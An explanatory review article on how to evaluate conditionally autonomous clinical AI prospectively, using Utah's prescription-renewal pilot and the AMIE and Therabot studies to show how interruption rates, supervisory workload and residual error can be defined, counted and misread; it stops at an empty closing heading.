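# Prospective evaluation of conditionally autonomous clinical AI: interruptions, supervisory workload and safety

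## What conditional autonomy means in clinical care

A conditionally autonomous clinical AI is a system that carries out a defined clinical task by itself, within set limits, while a clinician supervises it and can take over. The task might be renewing a repeat prescription, or drilling the hole for a dental implant along a path the dentist has approved. Prospective evaluation means testing such a system on real patients as their care happens, with measures chosen beforehand. Researchers can count harms to patients and interruptions, and measure the work of supervising. An interruption is an event that stops, blocks or changes the automated action, or passes it to a person, before it is complete.

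The supervisor is the clinician responsible for watching or reviewing what the system does. A low interruption rate is easy to misread because it may mean either that the system rarely errs or that the supervisor has stopped looking closely.

### From advice to action

Clinical AI has mostly given advice. Software marks a shadow on an X-ray or suggests a dose, and a clinician decides what to do. A wrong suggestion harms the patient only if the clinician accepts it. When a system acts instead of advising, its output takes effect unless somebody intervenes.

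Prescription renewal is a simple case of conditional autonomy, and Utah has been testing it with a system from Doctronic. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah waived the laws that keep AI programs from handling prescriptions, and that the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. When a patient asks for a renewal, the software checks the patient's prescription history, asks clinical questions, and then either recommends the renewal or passes the case to a physician. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, covers renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days for drugs that a licensed clinician has already prescribed. The system may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan.

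How much of this work the software does by itself is a matter of degree, and several authors have tried to number the degrees. The most recent scale comes from Shujaat (2026), in *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*. Shujaat wrote for dentists, but the levels carry over to a renewal without much strain:

| Level | Who starts the renewal | Who performs it | Who checks it | Who can stop it |
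|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, human-controlled | Clinician | Clinician | Clinician | Clinician, at any point before sending |
| 1, assistive | Clinician | Clinician, with software filling in the form | Clinician | Clinician, at any point before sending |
| 2, advisory | Clinician or patient | Software drafts, clinician sends | Clinician approves every draft | Clinician, by withholding approval |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Clinician authorises it | Software runs the checks and sends | Clinician monitors; software pauses at set checkpoints | Clinician, until the pharmacy has it |
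| 4, high autonomy | Software, or a patient's request | Software, from start to finish | Clinician sees exceptions and outcomes | Software hands over exceptions; clinician steps in at checkpoints |
| 5, full autonomy in a narrow setting | Software | Software | The institution, afterwards | Nobody in real time |

The important change comes between levels 2 and 3. At level 3, the system sends the prescription unless the clinician intervenes, instead of holding it until the clinician acts, as it does at level 2.

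Utah's pilot does not fit neatly on this scale. In its first phase, a physician approves each renewal before it reaches a pharmacist, which is level 2. In the second phase, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the software may send the refill directly to the pharmacist. No clinician starts the individual renewal, so on a strict reading this phase is closer to level 4 than to Shujaat's level 3. It is still conditional autonomy in the broader sense, as long as a clinician supervises and can take over.

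### Where the levels come from

The numbering began with cars. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the J3016 standard, defines six levels, from no automation at 0 to full automation at 5. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must constantly monitor the road, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*. Level 3 is "conditional driving automation", in which the system does all of the driving within a limited domain. According to FAME's *Level 3* (2025), an entry in a shared vocabulary for automated driving, the person's role then changes to being receptive to requests to intervene and responding appropriately.

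Two rules in the SAE standard also matter for medicine. First, a level applies to the feature running at a given moment, and a single car may have features at several levels. Second, a level describes the role the design expects of the human, regardless of what the human does. In SAE's example, a driver who neglects the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. A clinical system's level therefore describes what the supervisor should be doing, and an evaluation has to measure whether the supervisor does it.

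In *Medical robotics*, Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) adapted the idea to robots that treat patients. At their level 2, "task autonomy", a surgeon indicates where a running suture should go, and the robot sews it while the surgeon monitors and intervenes as needed. Their level 3 is called "conditional autonomy", but the condition is different. The robot generates strategies for the task, a human selects or approves one, and the robot then works without close oversight. Their example is a powered prosthetic leg that senses what the wearer wants to do and adjusts without the wearer's attention.

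Shujaat's level 3 is closer to the suturing robot than to level 3 in either of the earlier schemes. The clinician starts the task, and the system carries it out within a defined operating domain, with checkpoints before any irreversible step. The clinician monitors the system throughout and can interrupt and override it. "Conditional autonomy" therefore covers a driver who may look away until the car signals them to take over, a surgeon who approves a plan and steps back, and a dentist who is supposed to keep watching. These differences affect which kinds of interruption a study will count. In a level 3 car, most interruptions should be handovers, which the system starts by passing control to a person. With Shujaat's dentist watching the drill, there should also be supervisor stops, which the supervisor starts, and their absence would need explaining.

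Shujaat assigns autonomy levels to individual tasks, not whole products. In the paper's worked example, one implant system contains modules at different levels. The module that outlines the anatomy on a scan and waits for the dentist to confirm is level 2, and the robotic guidance module that follows the approved path is level 3. If a task seems to fit more than one level, it takes the highest level of delegated execution that its operating domain permits.

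The operating domain is the set of patients, tasks, settings and equipment for which developers have validated the system and in which it may act. Shujaat adapts it from the driving standard's "operational design domain" and adds elements that have no equivalent in driving, including contraindications and the window in which a step can still be undone. Utah's version is mainly a list of drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes about 190 common maintenance medications and excludes controlled substances, injectables, short-course antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The office has since removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and butalbital from the list.

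A boundary of this kind protects patients only if the system can detect when a case has crossed it. Doctronic's software works from a dispensing record, which, according to the memorandum, lacks recent kidney function, blood pressure trends, a new pregnancy, or a hospital discharge note that stopped the drug. A patient may be taking a drug on the list but still be unsuitable for the system because their kidneys have failed since the last visit. The dispensing record will not trigger a handover in that case, so the system depends on the patient to mention the kidney failure.

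Shujaat describes the framework as conceptual and says it has had neither empirical validation nor formal consensus development. For level 3 systems, Shujaat recommends a period of silent running, in which the system processes live cases without affecting care, followed by prospective clinical evaluation of safety, interruption rates, supervisory workload and behaviour under real-world conditions. These are sensible things to evaluate, but Shujaat does not define an interruption, say how to measure workload, or give an acceptable interruption rate. Two hospitals could therefore follow the recommendation and produce figures that cannot be compared.

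### Three ways to supervise

In live supervision, a clinician watches the system as it acts and can stop it immediately. This suits actions that take time. A dentist can stop a drilling robot partway through a cut but can't restore the bone it has already removed, so the checkpoint has to come before drilling starts. Live supervision makes little sense for a prescription renewal, because sending it takes only a moment and leaves little to interrupt.

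In review before release, a clinician checks each proposed action before it takes effect and can block or change it, so in principle every error is catchable. Under Utah's first phase, a licensed physician reviews every AI-generated renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) stressed this safeguard when the state's Medical Licensing Board worried about refills without clinical oversight. However, the errors a reviewer can catch depend on the information they see. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the physicians used the information the AI had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. A physician who relies only on that information will not know about a recent hospital stay if the patient never mentioned it.

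Later audit is different again, because the action has already taken effect. Utah approved an acne pilot by the company Nolla Health that goes through the stages in quick succession. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the pilot begins with review before release for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the software sends prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them weekly. After that, a physician spot-checks at least 10% each month, so a physician may never see as many as nine in ten prescriptions. An auditor who finds a mistake can call the patient, cancel any remaining supply and have the company fix the software, but cannot interrupt the prescription in question.

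In Utah's refill pilots, the software must still stop and hand over when it detects, for example, a worsening condition or a mismatch in the patient's record. A patient may also ask for a human at any point, and a pharmacist may escalate a refill to a physician at the company. But when a pilot moves from review before release to later audit, supervisors can no longer stop individual renewals, so those interruptions disappear whatever the system's error rate. A chart of interruptions across that date would show an improvement that comes entirely from the change in supervision.

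### Why stored cases are not enough

Developers usually begin by running the system on past cases and comparing its answers with what clinicians decided. Doctronic's application to Utah cited a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth encounters in which the system's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Such a test can expose a bad system with little effort, but it provides much less evidence about how a supervised system performs in practice.

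The first problem is that a stored case cannot answer new questions, and its record ends where the clinician was ready to decide. According to TechTarget, in the first five months of live renewals the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the other 9%, they wanted something more before deciding, such as a confirmatory laboratory result, which could not happen with the stored encounters. The 91% does not show a decline from the 99.2% for stored urgent-care encounters, because urgent-care visits and renewals are different tasks and the physicians were answering a different question.

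The more basic problem is that nobody was supervising the stored cases. Patients are exposed to residual error, the harmful or wrong actions that neither the system nor the supervisor stopped. If the system errs in a fraction *e* of its actions, and the supervisor catches a fraction *c* of those errors, the residual error rate is *e* × (1 − *c*). A test on stored cases estimates *e* at best. In an invented example, one system errs in 2% of renewals and its wary supervisor catches 90% of the errors, so 2 wrong renewals in 1,000 get through. A second system errs in 1%, but its supervisor has come to trust it and catches half of the errors, so 5 in 1,000 get through. The second system would still do better in any comparison on stored cases. Its supervisor shows automation complacency, which means checking a system less because one has come to expect it to be right. Shujaat names this as the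 principal risk at level 3.

A clinician working with an AI may perform worse than the clinician alone. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) notes that there is little evidence that AI support improves overall performance, and cites studies in which it lowered diagnostic sensitivity or anchored clinicians to a wrong diagnosis. Evaluations should therefore test the system and its supervisor together, under the form of supervision that the clinic will actually use. Research has been slow to do this. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 223 studies and found that the field was still concentrated in benchmarks and controlled evaluations.

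### Delegating whole cases, or checking every one

Jia and colleagues think that not every case needs both an AI and a clinician. They propose sending some cases to the AI alone, some to the clinician alone, and some to both. In their view, confidence scores alone can't determine where a case should go, because neural networks often give wrong answers with high confidence and because some decisions are too critical to delegate at any level of confidence. Their example is COBIx, a tool that reads large-bowel biopsies, which make up about 10% of laboratory tissue requests and are normal about 30–40% of the time. The tool would report a biopsy by itself only if it classified the tissue as normal with high confidence and the endoscopist also saw nothing abnormal. Any conflict between the two would go to a pathologist.

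Their argument is partly about workload, because checking every output gives clinicians an extra task. It is also about fairness, because a clinician who signs off outputs without the means to evaluate them can become a "liability sink", the person who takes the blame for a machine's mistake. They also cite a breast-screening study in which delegating some cases to AI raised sensitivity by 2.6% and specificity by 1.0%. This is weaker support than it looks, because the study was retrospective and compared delegation with radiologists working without AI. It doesn't show whether delegation is better than having a radiologist check every AI reading.

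Jia and colleagues raise some of the difficulties themselves. The normal cases that an AI would take are the quick ones, so removing a third of the cases removes much less than a third of the work. Trainees learn on simple cases and might run short of them. And the liability problem may only move to the clinicians who audit the AI's cases for its manufacturer. (Two of the co-authors, Simon Graham and David Snead, also co-founded the company Histofy; Graham led the earlier study that describes the COBIx algorithm.)

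The opposing view is that clinicians should keep the judgment in every case. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes autonomy in medicine as bounded and supervised, with people responsible for interpretation, consent, escalation and the final decision. Utah's Medical Licensing Board made the argument more concretely when it asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. It said a prescription renewal is itself a reassessment, when a clinician can adjust a dose or notice a side effect. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gave the example of a patient who mentions a headache or a rash at a renewal, and somebody then has to work out whether the drug is the cause.

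Utah's AI office answers that ordinary renewals often get no such attention. Its memorandum describes covering clinicians who approve refills from a queue with limited review of recent results, and pharmacists in most states who may issue certain refills based on dispensing history alone. The comparison is fair but limited, as the office concedes. Pharmacists talk to the patient face to face, and missing information matters most in chronic disease, which is all the pilot covers. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, repeats a stronger claim by Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, that the system is "infinitely safer than a human doctor". Agreement rates cannot support that claim because they do not measure harm.

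Much of the dispute is about how much the clinician's check adds, and the pilot provides a little early evidence. Physicians held back on 9% of the renewals that the system recommended, so their review had some effect. It is less clear whether it prevented much harm. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents and described the disagreements between system and clinicians as ranging from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk. Doctronic supplied the analyses of those disagreements. A physician also approved every renewal during this period, so the safety record reflects the software and the physician together and doesn't show how the software would perform alone.

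## How to define and count interruptions

In Utah's renewal pilot, the software handed over 28% of cases, and physicians held back on 9% of the other 72%, or about 6% of all cases. The pilot's interruption rate could be 6%, 9%, 28% or 34%, depending on which events researchers count and what they divide by. All four figures are valid, but researchers should choose one definition before a study starts, because afterwards they will know which one makes the system look best.

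### Six kinds of event

Interruptions can have quite different meanings. A supervisor who stops a chatbot because it is giving dangerous advice and a patient who leaves the chat to answer the door have both interrupted it, but only the supervisor has found an error. A usable scheme separates at least six types:

| Type | What happens | Example | Extra detail to log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor stop | The supervisor ends or blocks the action for a clinical reason | A dentist halts a drilling robot | What the supervisor saw, and how far the action had gone |
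| Handover | The system passes the case to a clinician | Renewal software finds a mismatch in the patient's record | The rule that fired, and how long the clinician took to respond |
| Correction without stopping | The supervisor changes or adds something and the system carries on | A physician corrects a date during a chat | The original output, and whether the patient had acted on it |
| Patient request | The patient asks to stop or to speak to a person | A patient prefers to wait for the doctor | The patient's reason, in their own words |
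| Technical failure | Software, equipment or a connection breaks down | The chat freezes | Whose equipment failed, and how the patient got care afterwards |
| Exit from the operating domain | The case turns out to lie outside the system's limits | A patient mentions a pregnancy that the record lacks | Which limit the case crossed, and what the system had already done |

Some events fit two rows. If the software detects the pregnancy and calls a clinician, the event is both a handover and an exit from the operating domain. If the supervisor notices the pregnancy first, the event is both a supervisor stop and an exit. One workable rule is to count each event under one type, giving the last three rows priority, and to record separately who or what started the interruption. Analysts can then still find every handover and supervisor stop in the log.

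Every log entry should record the time, the trigger, who acted, the severity and what followed. It needs at least two times, when the problem first appeared and when somebody acted on it, because the gap between them is how long the patient was exposed. The trigger should be specific, such as "recommended a drug the patient is allergic to" rather than "safety concern". *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) proposes a taxonomy of errors in AI summaries of medical text that a research team could adapt. The log should identify each supervisor by a code. It should also record the software version, because developers sometimes change the model during a study.

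Each interruption needs two severity ratings, one for the harm that happened and one for the harm that would probably have happened if nobody had stepped in. A clinician other than the supervisor should make the second rating, because a supervisor who has just stopped a system has some incentive to believe the stop was necessary. Following up the patient helps separate useful interruptions from false alarms. In an invented entry, the software recommends renewing a blood-pressure drug at 10:42, and physician 3 blocks the renewal at 10:44 because the patient has mentioned dizziness. A second clinician rates the harm avoided as moderate. The patient's blood pressure turns out to be low, and two days later physician 3 renews the drug at half the dose.

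Corrections are the hardest type to classify, because an interruption has to come before the action is complete. If the study treats a whole chat as one action, a supervisor who fixes an error halfway through has interrupted it. If it treats each message as an action, the same correction comes too late to count as an interruption, because the patient has already read the message. Either definition is defensible, but the protocol should state which one the study uses. The log should still include corrections made after the action is complete, in a separate category.

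### What to divide by

Suppose five patients use a chatbot under live supervision, with these invented results:

| Patient | Messages sent by the system | Hours of chat | Interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 20 | 1.0 | 0 |
| C | 20 | 0.5 | 1 |
| D | 30 | 1.0 | 0 |
| E | 120 | 5.0 | 5 |
| Total | 200 | 8.0 | 6 |

Two of the five patients (40%) had an interruption. The average is 1.2 interruptions per patient, 3 per 100 messages, or 0.75 per hour of automated operation. A company could accurately advertise that 97% of messages went out without interruption, and a critic could reply, just as accurately, that the system needed help with two patients in five.

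The best denominator depends on the task. Prescription renewals are distinct actions, so they can be counted individually and a rate per renewal makes sense. For a system that acts continuously, a rate per hour is better because it is hard to say where one action ends and the next begins. Patients will mostly want to know how likely something is to go wrong in their own care, so they need the proportion of patients affected. Rates per action and per hour are easy to distort. If a developer makes a chatbot's messages half as long and it sends twice as many, the rate per message halves without anyone being safer. Someone who types slowly adds hours without adding much risk. Studies should therefore publish the raw totals so that readers can calculate the other rates.

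In the invented data, patient E accounts for five of the six interruptions. Without E, the rate falls from 3 to 1.25 per 100 messages. E may have a complicated illness, or the chatbot may have kept repeating an early mistake. A sensible rule is to count repeated interruptions from the same cause in one session as a single episode, and to record how many times the supervisor had to act. Even then, five episodes in one patient are weaker evidence about the next patient than one episode in each of five patients. The usual formulas for a confidence interval assume independent events, so they would give too narrow an interval here.

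The same problem arises with supervisors. Some clinicians step in at the first odd sentence and others wait to see whether the system recovers. If two supervisors watch 50 cases each, and one stops ten while the other stops none, the overall rate is 10%, but that is a poor guide to what a third supervisor would do. Statisticians allow for this with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

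Here *m* is the number of cases per supervisor, and *ρ* (the intraclass correlation) measures how much more alike results are under the same supervisor than across supervisors. Suppose seven supervisors share 100 cases, about 14 each, and *ρ* is 0.05. The design effect is then about 1.7, so the 100 cases provide roughly as much information as 60 independent ones. Each additional case for the same seven supervisors adds less information, and their total can never exceed the equivalent of 140 independent cases (7 ÷ 0.05), although recruiting more supervisors raises that limit.

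### The AMIE study

AMIE, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, is a medical chatbot that Google built for research. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE on patients of a primary care clinic at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between April and November 2025. The study came out as a preprint in March 2026 and in *The Lancet* in October. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded it.

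AMIE asked patients about their symptoms by text chat up to five days before an urgent care appointment, then suggested possible diagnoses for them to discuss with their doctor. The doctor received the transcript and a summary. AMIE did not treat anyone. It drafted a management plan, but the researchers stored it without showing it to the patient or the doctor.

The study is still relevant to conditional autonomy because AMIE chose its questions and sent its messages without waiting for approval, while a physician watched and could stop it. A message can also do harm, for instance by reassuring a patient who should go to hospital. Google Research's earlier *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*, which describes a related system for simulated visits, took a stricter line and said that licensed professionals must approve individual diagnoses before patients hear them. In the Boston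 clinic, live supervision replaced review before release, and AMIE gave patients its list directly, with disclaimers.

One physician watched each chat through a video call in which the patient shared their screen. Seven internists took turns, and their cameras and microphones were off during the chat. Their training told them to step in if any of four criteria applied:

- immediate concern about harm to the patient or someone else
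- significant emotional distress related to the AI
- potential for clinical harm, in the supervisor's judgment
- an explicit request from the patient to end the session

After each chat, the supervisor spoke to the patient, answered concerns and corrected any errors, then filled in a short survey on whether a safety interruption had occurred and, if so, what type. Supervisors completed the survey every time.

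There were no safety stops in 100 completed conversations. *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026), Google's announcement of the preprint, presents this as evidence that AMIE was conversationally safe. It is some evidence, though 100 conversations cannot rule out rare harms. The result also depends on the rules for stopping. A supervising physician who noticed a mistake that wasn't urgent could wait a few minutes and correct it in the conversation after the chat. The same chats might have produced some stops in a clinic without that arrangement. The fourth criterion would cause a different problem in a larger study, because it counts a patient who just wants to stop in the same total as one at risk of suicide.

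### What the zero left out

The 100 conversations were those that patients finished, which leaves out 14 (12%) of the 114 patients who started. Five could not complete the study because the system failed. Another seven had technical problems of their own or deviated from the study protocol. Brodeur and colleagues give one figure for both, so we can't separate those technical problems from the protocol deviations.

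The last two met an exclusion criterion during the chat, one related to pregnancy and one to mental health. In both cases, the reason for the visit in the patient's chart differed from what the patient wanted to discuss. Both chats left the operating domain and, as with Doctronic's dispensing records, no one could have known this from the information available beforehand. Excluding them did not require a judgment that AMIE was unsafe, so they do not appear among the safety stops. In routine use, such exits would be among the most important interruptions to record.

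Supervisors also made remarks to patients without stopping the chat, and the number of these differs between accounts of the study. In the preprint, Brodeur and colleagues describe three, which the supervisors made either during the chat or at its end:

- a question about symptoms, to rule out an emergency that the patient turned out not to have
- an explanation of when the patient should seek emergency care
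- a correction, after AMIE had placed a patient's past surgery in the future

The accounts of the *Lancet* version give higher numbers. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* and Digital Trends' *A clinical study with Google’s special chatbot shows a strong future* both report one hallucination (a false statement the AI made up) and five clarifications. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to "as many as six" chats, so the hallucination and one of the clarifications may have come from the same chat.

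The hallucination is almost certainly the surgery date, since Portfolio's *Meglepő klinikai vizsgálat* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says AMIE gave a past date as a future one. The difference is therefore in the number of clarifications, which is two in the preprint and five in the later accounts. Extra patients cannot explain the increase, because the *Lancet* analysis covers 98 people, leaving out two who finished the chat but missed their appointment. The press accounts give no reason for the change, but the most likely explanation is that the researchers later counted a wider range of remarks. Portfolio's example of a clarification is a doctor adding an explanation after AMIE listed cancer as a possible diagnosis, and neither of the two in the preprint fits that description.

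The choice of what to count makes a large difference to the result:

| Event | Count | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety stop under the four criteria | 0 | 100 completed chats | 0% |
| Supervisor's remark, preprint | 3 | 100 completed chats | 3% |
| Chat with a correction or clarification, *Lancet* version | 5 or 6 | 98 patients | 5–6% |
| Exit from the operating domain | 2 | 114 started chats | 2% |
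| System failure | 5 | 114 started chats | 4% |
| Patient's technical problem or protocol deviation | 7 | 114 started chats | 6% |

The question about a possible emergency shows how much a definition can affect the count. The supervisor was worried enough to check, and a slightly stricter reading of the third criterion, "potential for clinical harm", would have changed the study's count from zero to one.

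At least one possible harm came to light through a survey of the doctors who saw the patients after the chats. Libnanews' *AMIE* reports that a clinician rated one case as somewhat harmful, fearing that the mention of lymphoma, a cancer, had made the patient anxious. The doctors filled in the survey for only 60 of the 98 visits. A supervisor watching a chat cannot see distress that builds up over the following days, so a study also needs to follow up the patients whose chats went smoothly.

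### Who took part, and who was watching

The researchers chose patients for whom a stop was less likely. Clinic staff had already ruled out anyone who needed emergency care, and the study excluded known pregnancies and mental health complaints. Participants had to be existing patients of the clinic, speak English as their primary language, and have a laptop or desktop computer. The trial's registration, which Veeva's *AMIEs clinical conversational abilities in an urgent care setting* reproduces, also excluded follow-up visits. These limits are reasonable for a first study, but they make the operating domain narrow. As a result, no participant was sick enough to need the emergency department, so AMIE never had to make the handover that matters most in triage.

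Patients also knew that a physician was watching. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that this may have improved the results through the Hawthorne effect, in which people change their behaviour when they are observed. They suggest that patients were probably less inclined to challenge AMIE with claims from the internet, which can push a language model towards unsafe answers. The physician's presence may also have kept patients in the chat. Portfolio reports that Adam Rodman, who led the study at the hospital, told reporters that patients would not have trusted the chatbot without a real doctor behind it. Patients who trust a system less might ask to stop more often, so the count of zero may not hold in a clinic where nobody is watching.

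### The Therabot trial

Therabot is a chatbot that provides psychotherapy. In a trial published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Dartmouth researchers gave it to people with depression, with anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder, and compared them with a control group. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, a summary from the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, reports that symptoms fell more with Therabot than in the control group at four and eight weeks. Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as a patient expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate responses, such as medical advice.

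Reporting the two causes separately makes these numbers much more useful. The 13 corrections were for the chatbot's own mistakes, but the 15 safety interventions are a poor measure of the software's quality because suicidal thoughts are a risk in this group of patients however good the chatbot is. If a later version needed only 3 corrections but was tested on sicker patients, a single total might not fall. Similarly, AMIE's zero and Therabot's 28 do not show that AMIE is safer, because the AMIE study excluded the complaints that Therabot was meant to treat.

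Supervision also differed between the two studies. Brodeur and colleagues report that Therabot's staff monitored all of its responses and contacted patients when a response was inappropriate or raised an immediate safety concern. By then, the patient could already have read the message. If each message counts as an action, many of the 13 corrections may have been late corrections rather than interruptions, and their importance depends on how long each mistake went uncorrected. Brodeur and colleagues also mention stricter supervision of Mo, a chatbot from Alan Health, in which a physician must rate each reply within 15 minutes.

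According to MedPath's *First clinical trial shows AI therapy bot effective for depression and anxiety*, Nicholas Jacobson, one of the researchers, personally monitored all of the messages. Using one monitor keeps the counting standard consistent, but it is an extreme case of clustering by supervisor, because another person might have corrected 5 responses or 40.

*The Therabot study*, a blog post by the software vendor Upheal, reports that when Therabot detected high-risk content, it urged the user to call 911 or a crisis line and offered a button for doing so. These prompts resemble handovers, but they sent the patient to an outside service rather than the supervising clinician. A count of staff interventions leaves out these software-generated events. Logging both would make it possible to count how often the software and the staff detected the same crisis.

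The right denominator is also far from obvious. Each AMIE patient had one conversation, while Therabot's users sent an average of 260 messages and spent 6.18 hours with it over four weeks. At those averages, its roughly 100 users would have sent about 26,000 messages over 618 hours. The 28 interventions would then come to about 28 per 100 users, 1 per 1,000 user messages, or one every 22 hours of use.

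Those averages hide large differences between patients. Users sent between 1 and 1,557 messages each (National Elf Service, *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*), so some had far more opportunity than others for something to go wrong. The 15 safety interventions are counted by occasion rather than by person, so they could represent 15 patients who each needed one intervention, or a few in repeated crisis who should not have been using a chatbot.

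## What an interruption rate says about safety

Therabot's staff corrected 13 inappropriate responses, but we can't determine from that count how many others needed correcting. Every interruption rate has the same gap because it leaves out the mistakes that nobody stopped. It also includes interruptions of some actions that were fine.

### Two systems with the same rate

Three quantities determine an interruption rate:

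- *e*, the share of the system's actions that are wrong
- *d*, the share of wrong actions that the supervisor or the system itself stops
- *f*, the share of correct actions that one of them stops anyway

(*d* is slightly broader than the *c* in the earlier formula for residual error, which covered only what the supervisor caught.)

Wrong actions that somebody stops make up *e* × *d* of the total. Correct actions make up 1 − *e* of the total, and a share *f* of those also ends in an interruption. Adding the two gives the interruption rate, and the residual error rate has the same form as before:

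interruption rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

residual error rate = *e* × (1 − *d*)

Here are two invented systems that each carry out 1,000 actions:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions | 40 | 10 |
| Wrong actions stopped | 20 | 9 |
| Correct actions stopped | about 10 | about 21 |
| All interruptions | about 30 (3%) | about 30 (3%) |
| Wrong actions that reach patients | 20 | 1 |

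A and B both have an interruption rate of 3%, but A leaves 20 times as many residual errors. In principle, a 3% rate is compatible with any residual error rate from zero to 97%, because the 970 uninterrupted actions out of 1,000 could all be right or all be wrong.

Changes in the rate are just as hard to interpret. Suppose A's rate falls from 3% to 2%. The developers may have halved the errors from 40 to 20, of which the supervisor still catches half, so 10 reach patients instead of 20. Or the software may be unchanged and the supervisor may have grown complacent, catching only 10 of the 40 errors, so 30 reach patients.

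The interruption rate can rise when a system becomes safer. In May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed extra questions before each refill of the anti-clotting drugs apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel. Doctronic's software would ask about bleeding, neurological symptoms, interacting drugs and invasive procedures, and any "yes" would send the case to a physician. This would add handovers, many of them for harmless bruises, but it should also catch some dangerous refills.

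### Checking what nobody stopped

The most important missing number is the share of uninterrupted actions that were wrong. A research team can estimate it by having a clinician check a random sample of those actions against the fullest record available. In the invented example, where A and B each have 970 uninterrupted actions, a perfect audit of them all would find errors in 2.1% of A's and 0.1% of B's.

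The audit sample has to be random because the cases that attract attention are unusual. If auditors look only at renewals that led to a complaint, they will miss the patient who feels fine while their kidneys are slowly failing. A team may still sample risky drugs more heavily, as long as it reweights the results to match the real mix of cases.

Small audits can miss a problem. If the team audits 10% of A's uninterrupted actions, it should find about two errors, but it has roughly a one in eight chance of finding none.

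Auditors also make mistakes, which matter most when the system makes few errors. If an auditor wrongly faults 1% of correct actions, a full audit of B would report about 11 errors, ten of them false. A second clinician should therefore check the apparent errors and a sample of the actions that the first auditor passed. If the second clinician checked only the apparent errors, the error count could fall but not rise.

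### Judging the interruptions

The team also needs to know what share of interruptions stopped a real error. In the example, that share is 67% for A and 30% for B. A looks better on this measure alone, even though it is the more dangerous system. B's supervisor catches nearly every error, but B makes so few errors that needless interruptions outnumber useful ones.

Reviewers should make this judgment blind to the supervisor's decision and the patient's outcome. They should receive a mixture of interrupted and uninterrupted cases, each cut off just before the action would have taken effect. This is fairly easy for prescriptions. It is harder for chats because an interrupted transcript ends in the middle, so the team would have to cut the uninterrupted transcripts at similar points.

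Reviewers should judge separately whether the action was wrong and whether it was reasonable to stop it. For example, a physician might hold a blood-pressure prescription to check the patient's potassium and find it normal. Stopping was reasonable, but the prescription was correct, so the stop counts as needless in the formula.

The two reviews together are enough to recover the hidden quantities. If *I* is the interruption rate, *p* is the share of interruptions that stopped an error, and *m* is the share of uninterrupted actions that were wrong, then:

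*e* = *I* × *p* + (1 − *I*) × *m*

*d* = *I* × *p* ÷ *e*

For system A, the supervisor stops 3% of actions, and 67% of those are errors, so stopped errors make up 2% of all actions. Of the 97% that go ahead, 2.1% are errors, which is also 2% of all actions. The system errs in 4% of its actions, and the supervisor catches half of those errors. This estimate of *d* comes from ordinary cases, in which errors may be scarce, so researchers can also test supervisors with deliberate failures.

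Interpreting an interruption rate also requires estimating what would have happened without the interruptions. Many wrong actions do no harm, and other safeguards might have stopped some of the rest. For example, a pharmacist might have blocked a wrong prescription if the physician had not. Evaluators can ask several clinicians independently what would probably have followed, and publish how far they disagree. They can also let a copy of the software continue in a test environment to see whether it would have corrected itself. With a chatbot, a person or another program has to play the patient from that point on, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on how realistic the imitation is.

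### The bias from checking only interrupted cases

Checking only the interrupted cases takes less work, since the log already lists them, but it makes supervision look perfect. For system A, reviewers would find only the 20 errors that the supervisor stopped. They would conclude that the system errs in 2% of its actions, when the true rate is 4%, and that the supervisor misses nothing. If the supervisor became complacent and caught only 10 errors, the measured error rate would fall to 1%.

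Researchers who study diagnostic tests call this *verification bias*. It arises when patients who test positive are more likely to have the definitive test than those who test negative, so the study undercounts the cases that the first test missed.

The same bias can mislead developers. Suppose A's developers use the log to fix the 20 errors that the supervisor caught. The interruption rate falls from 3% to about 1%, and the company can truthfully report that it fixed every known error. Patients are no safer, because the 20 errors that the supervisor missed still reach them, and these are the kind that this supervisor tends to miss.

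### Disengagements in self-driving cars

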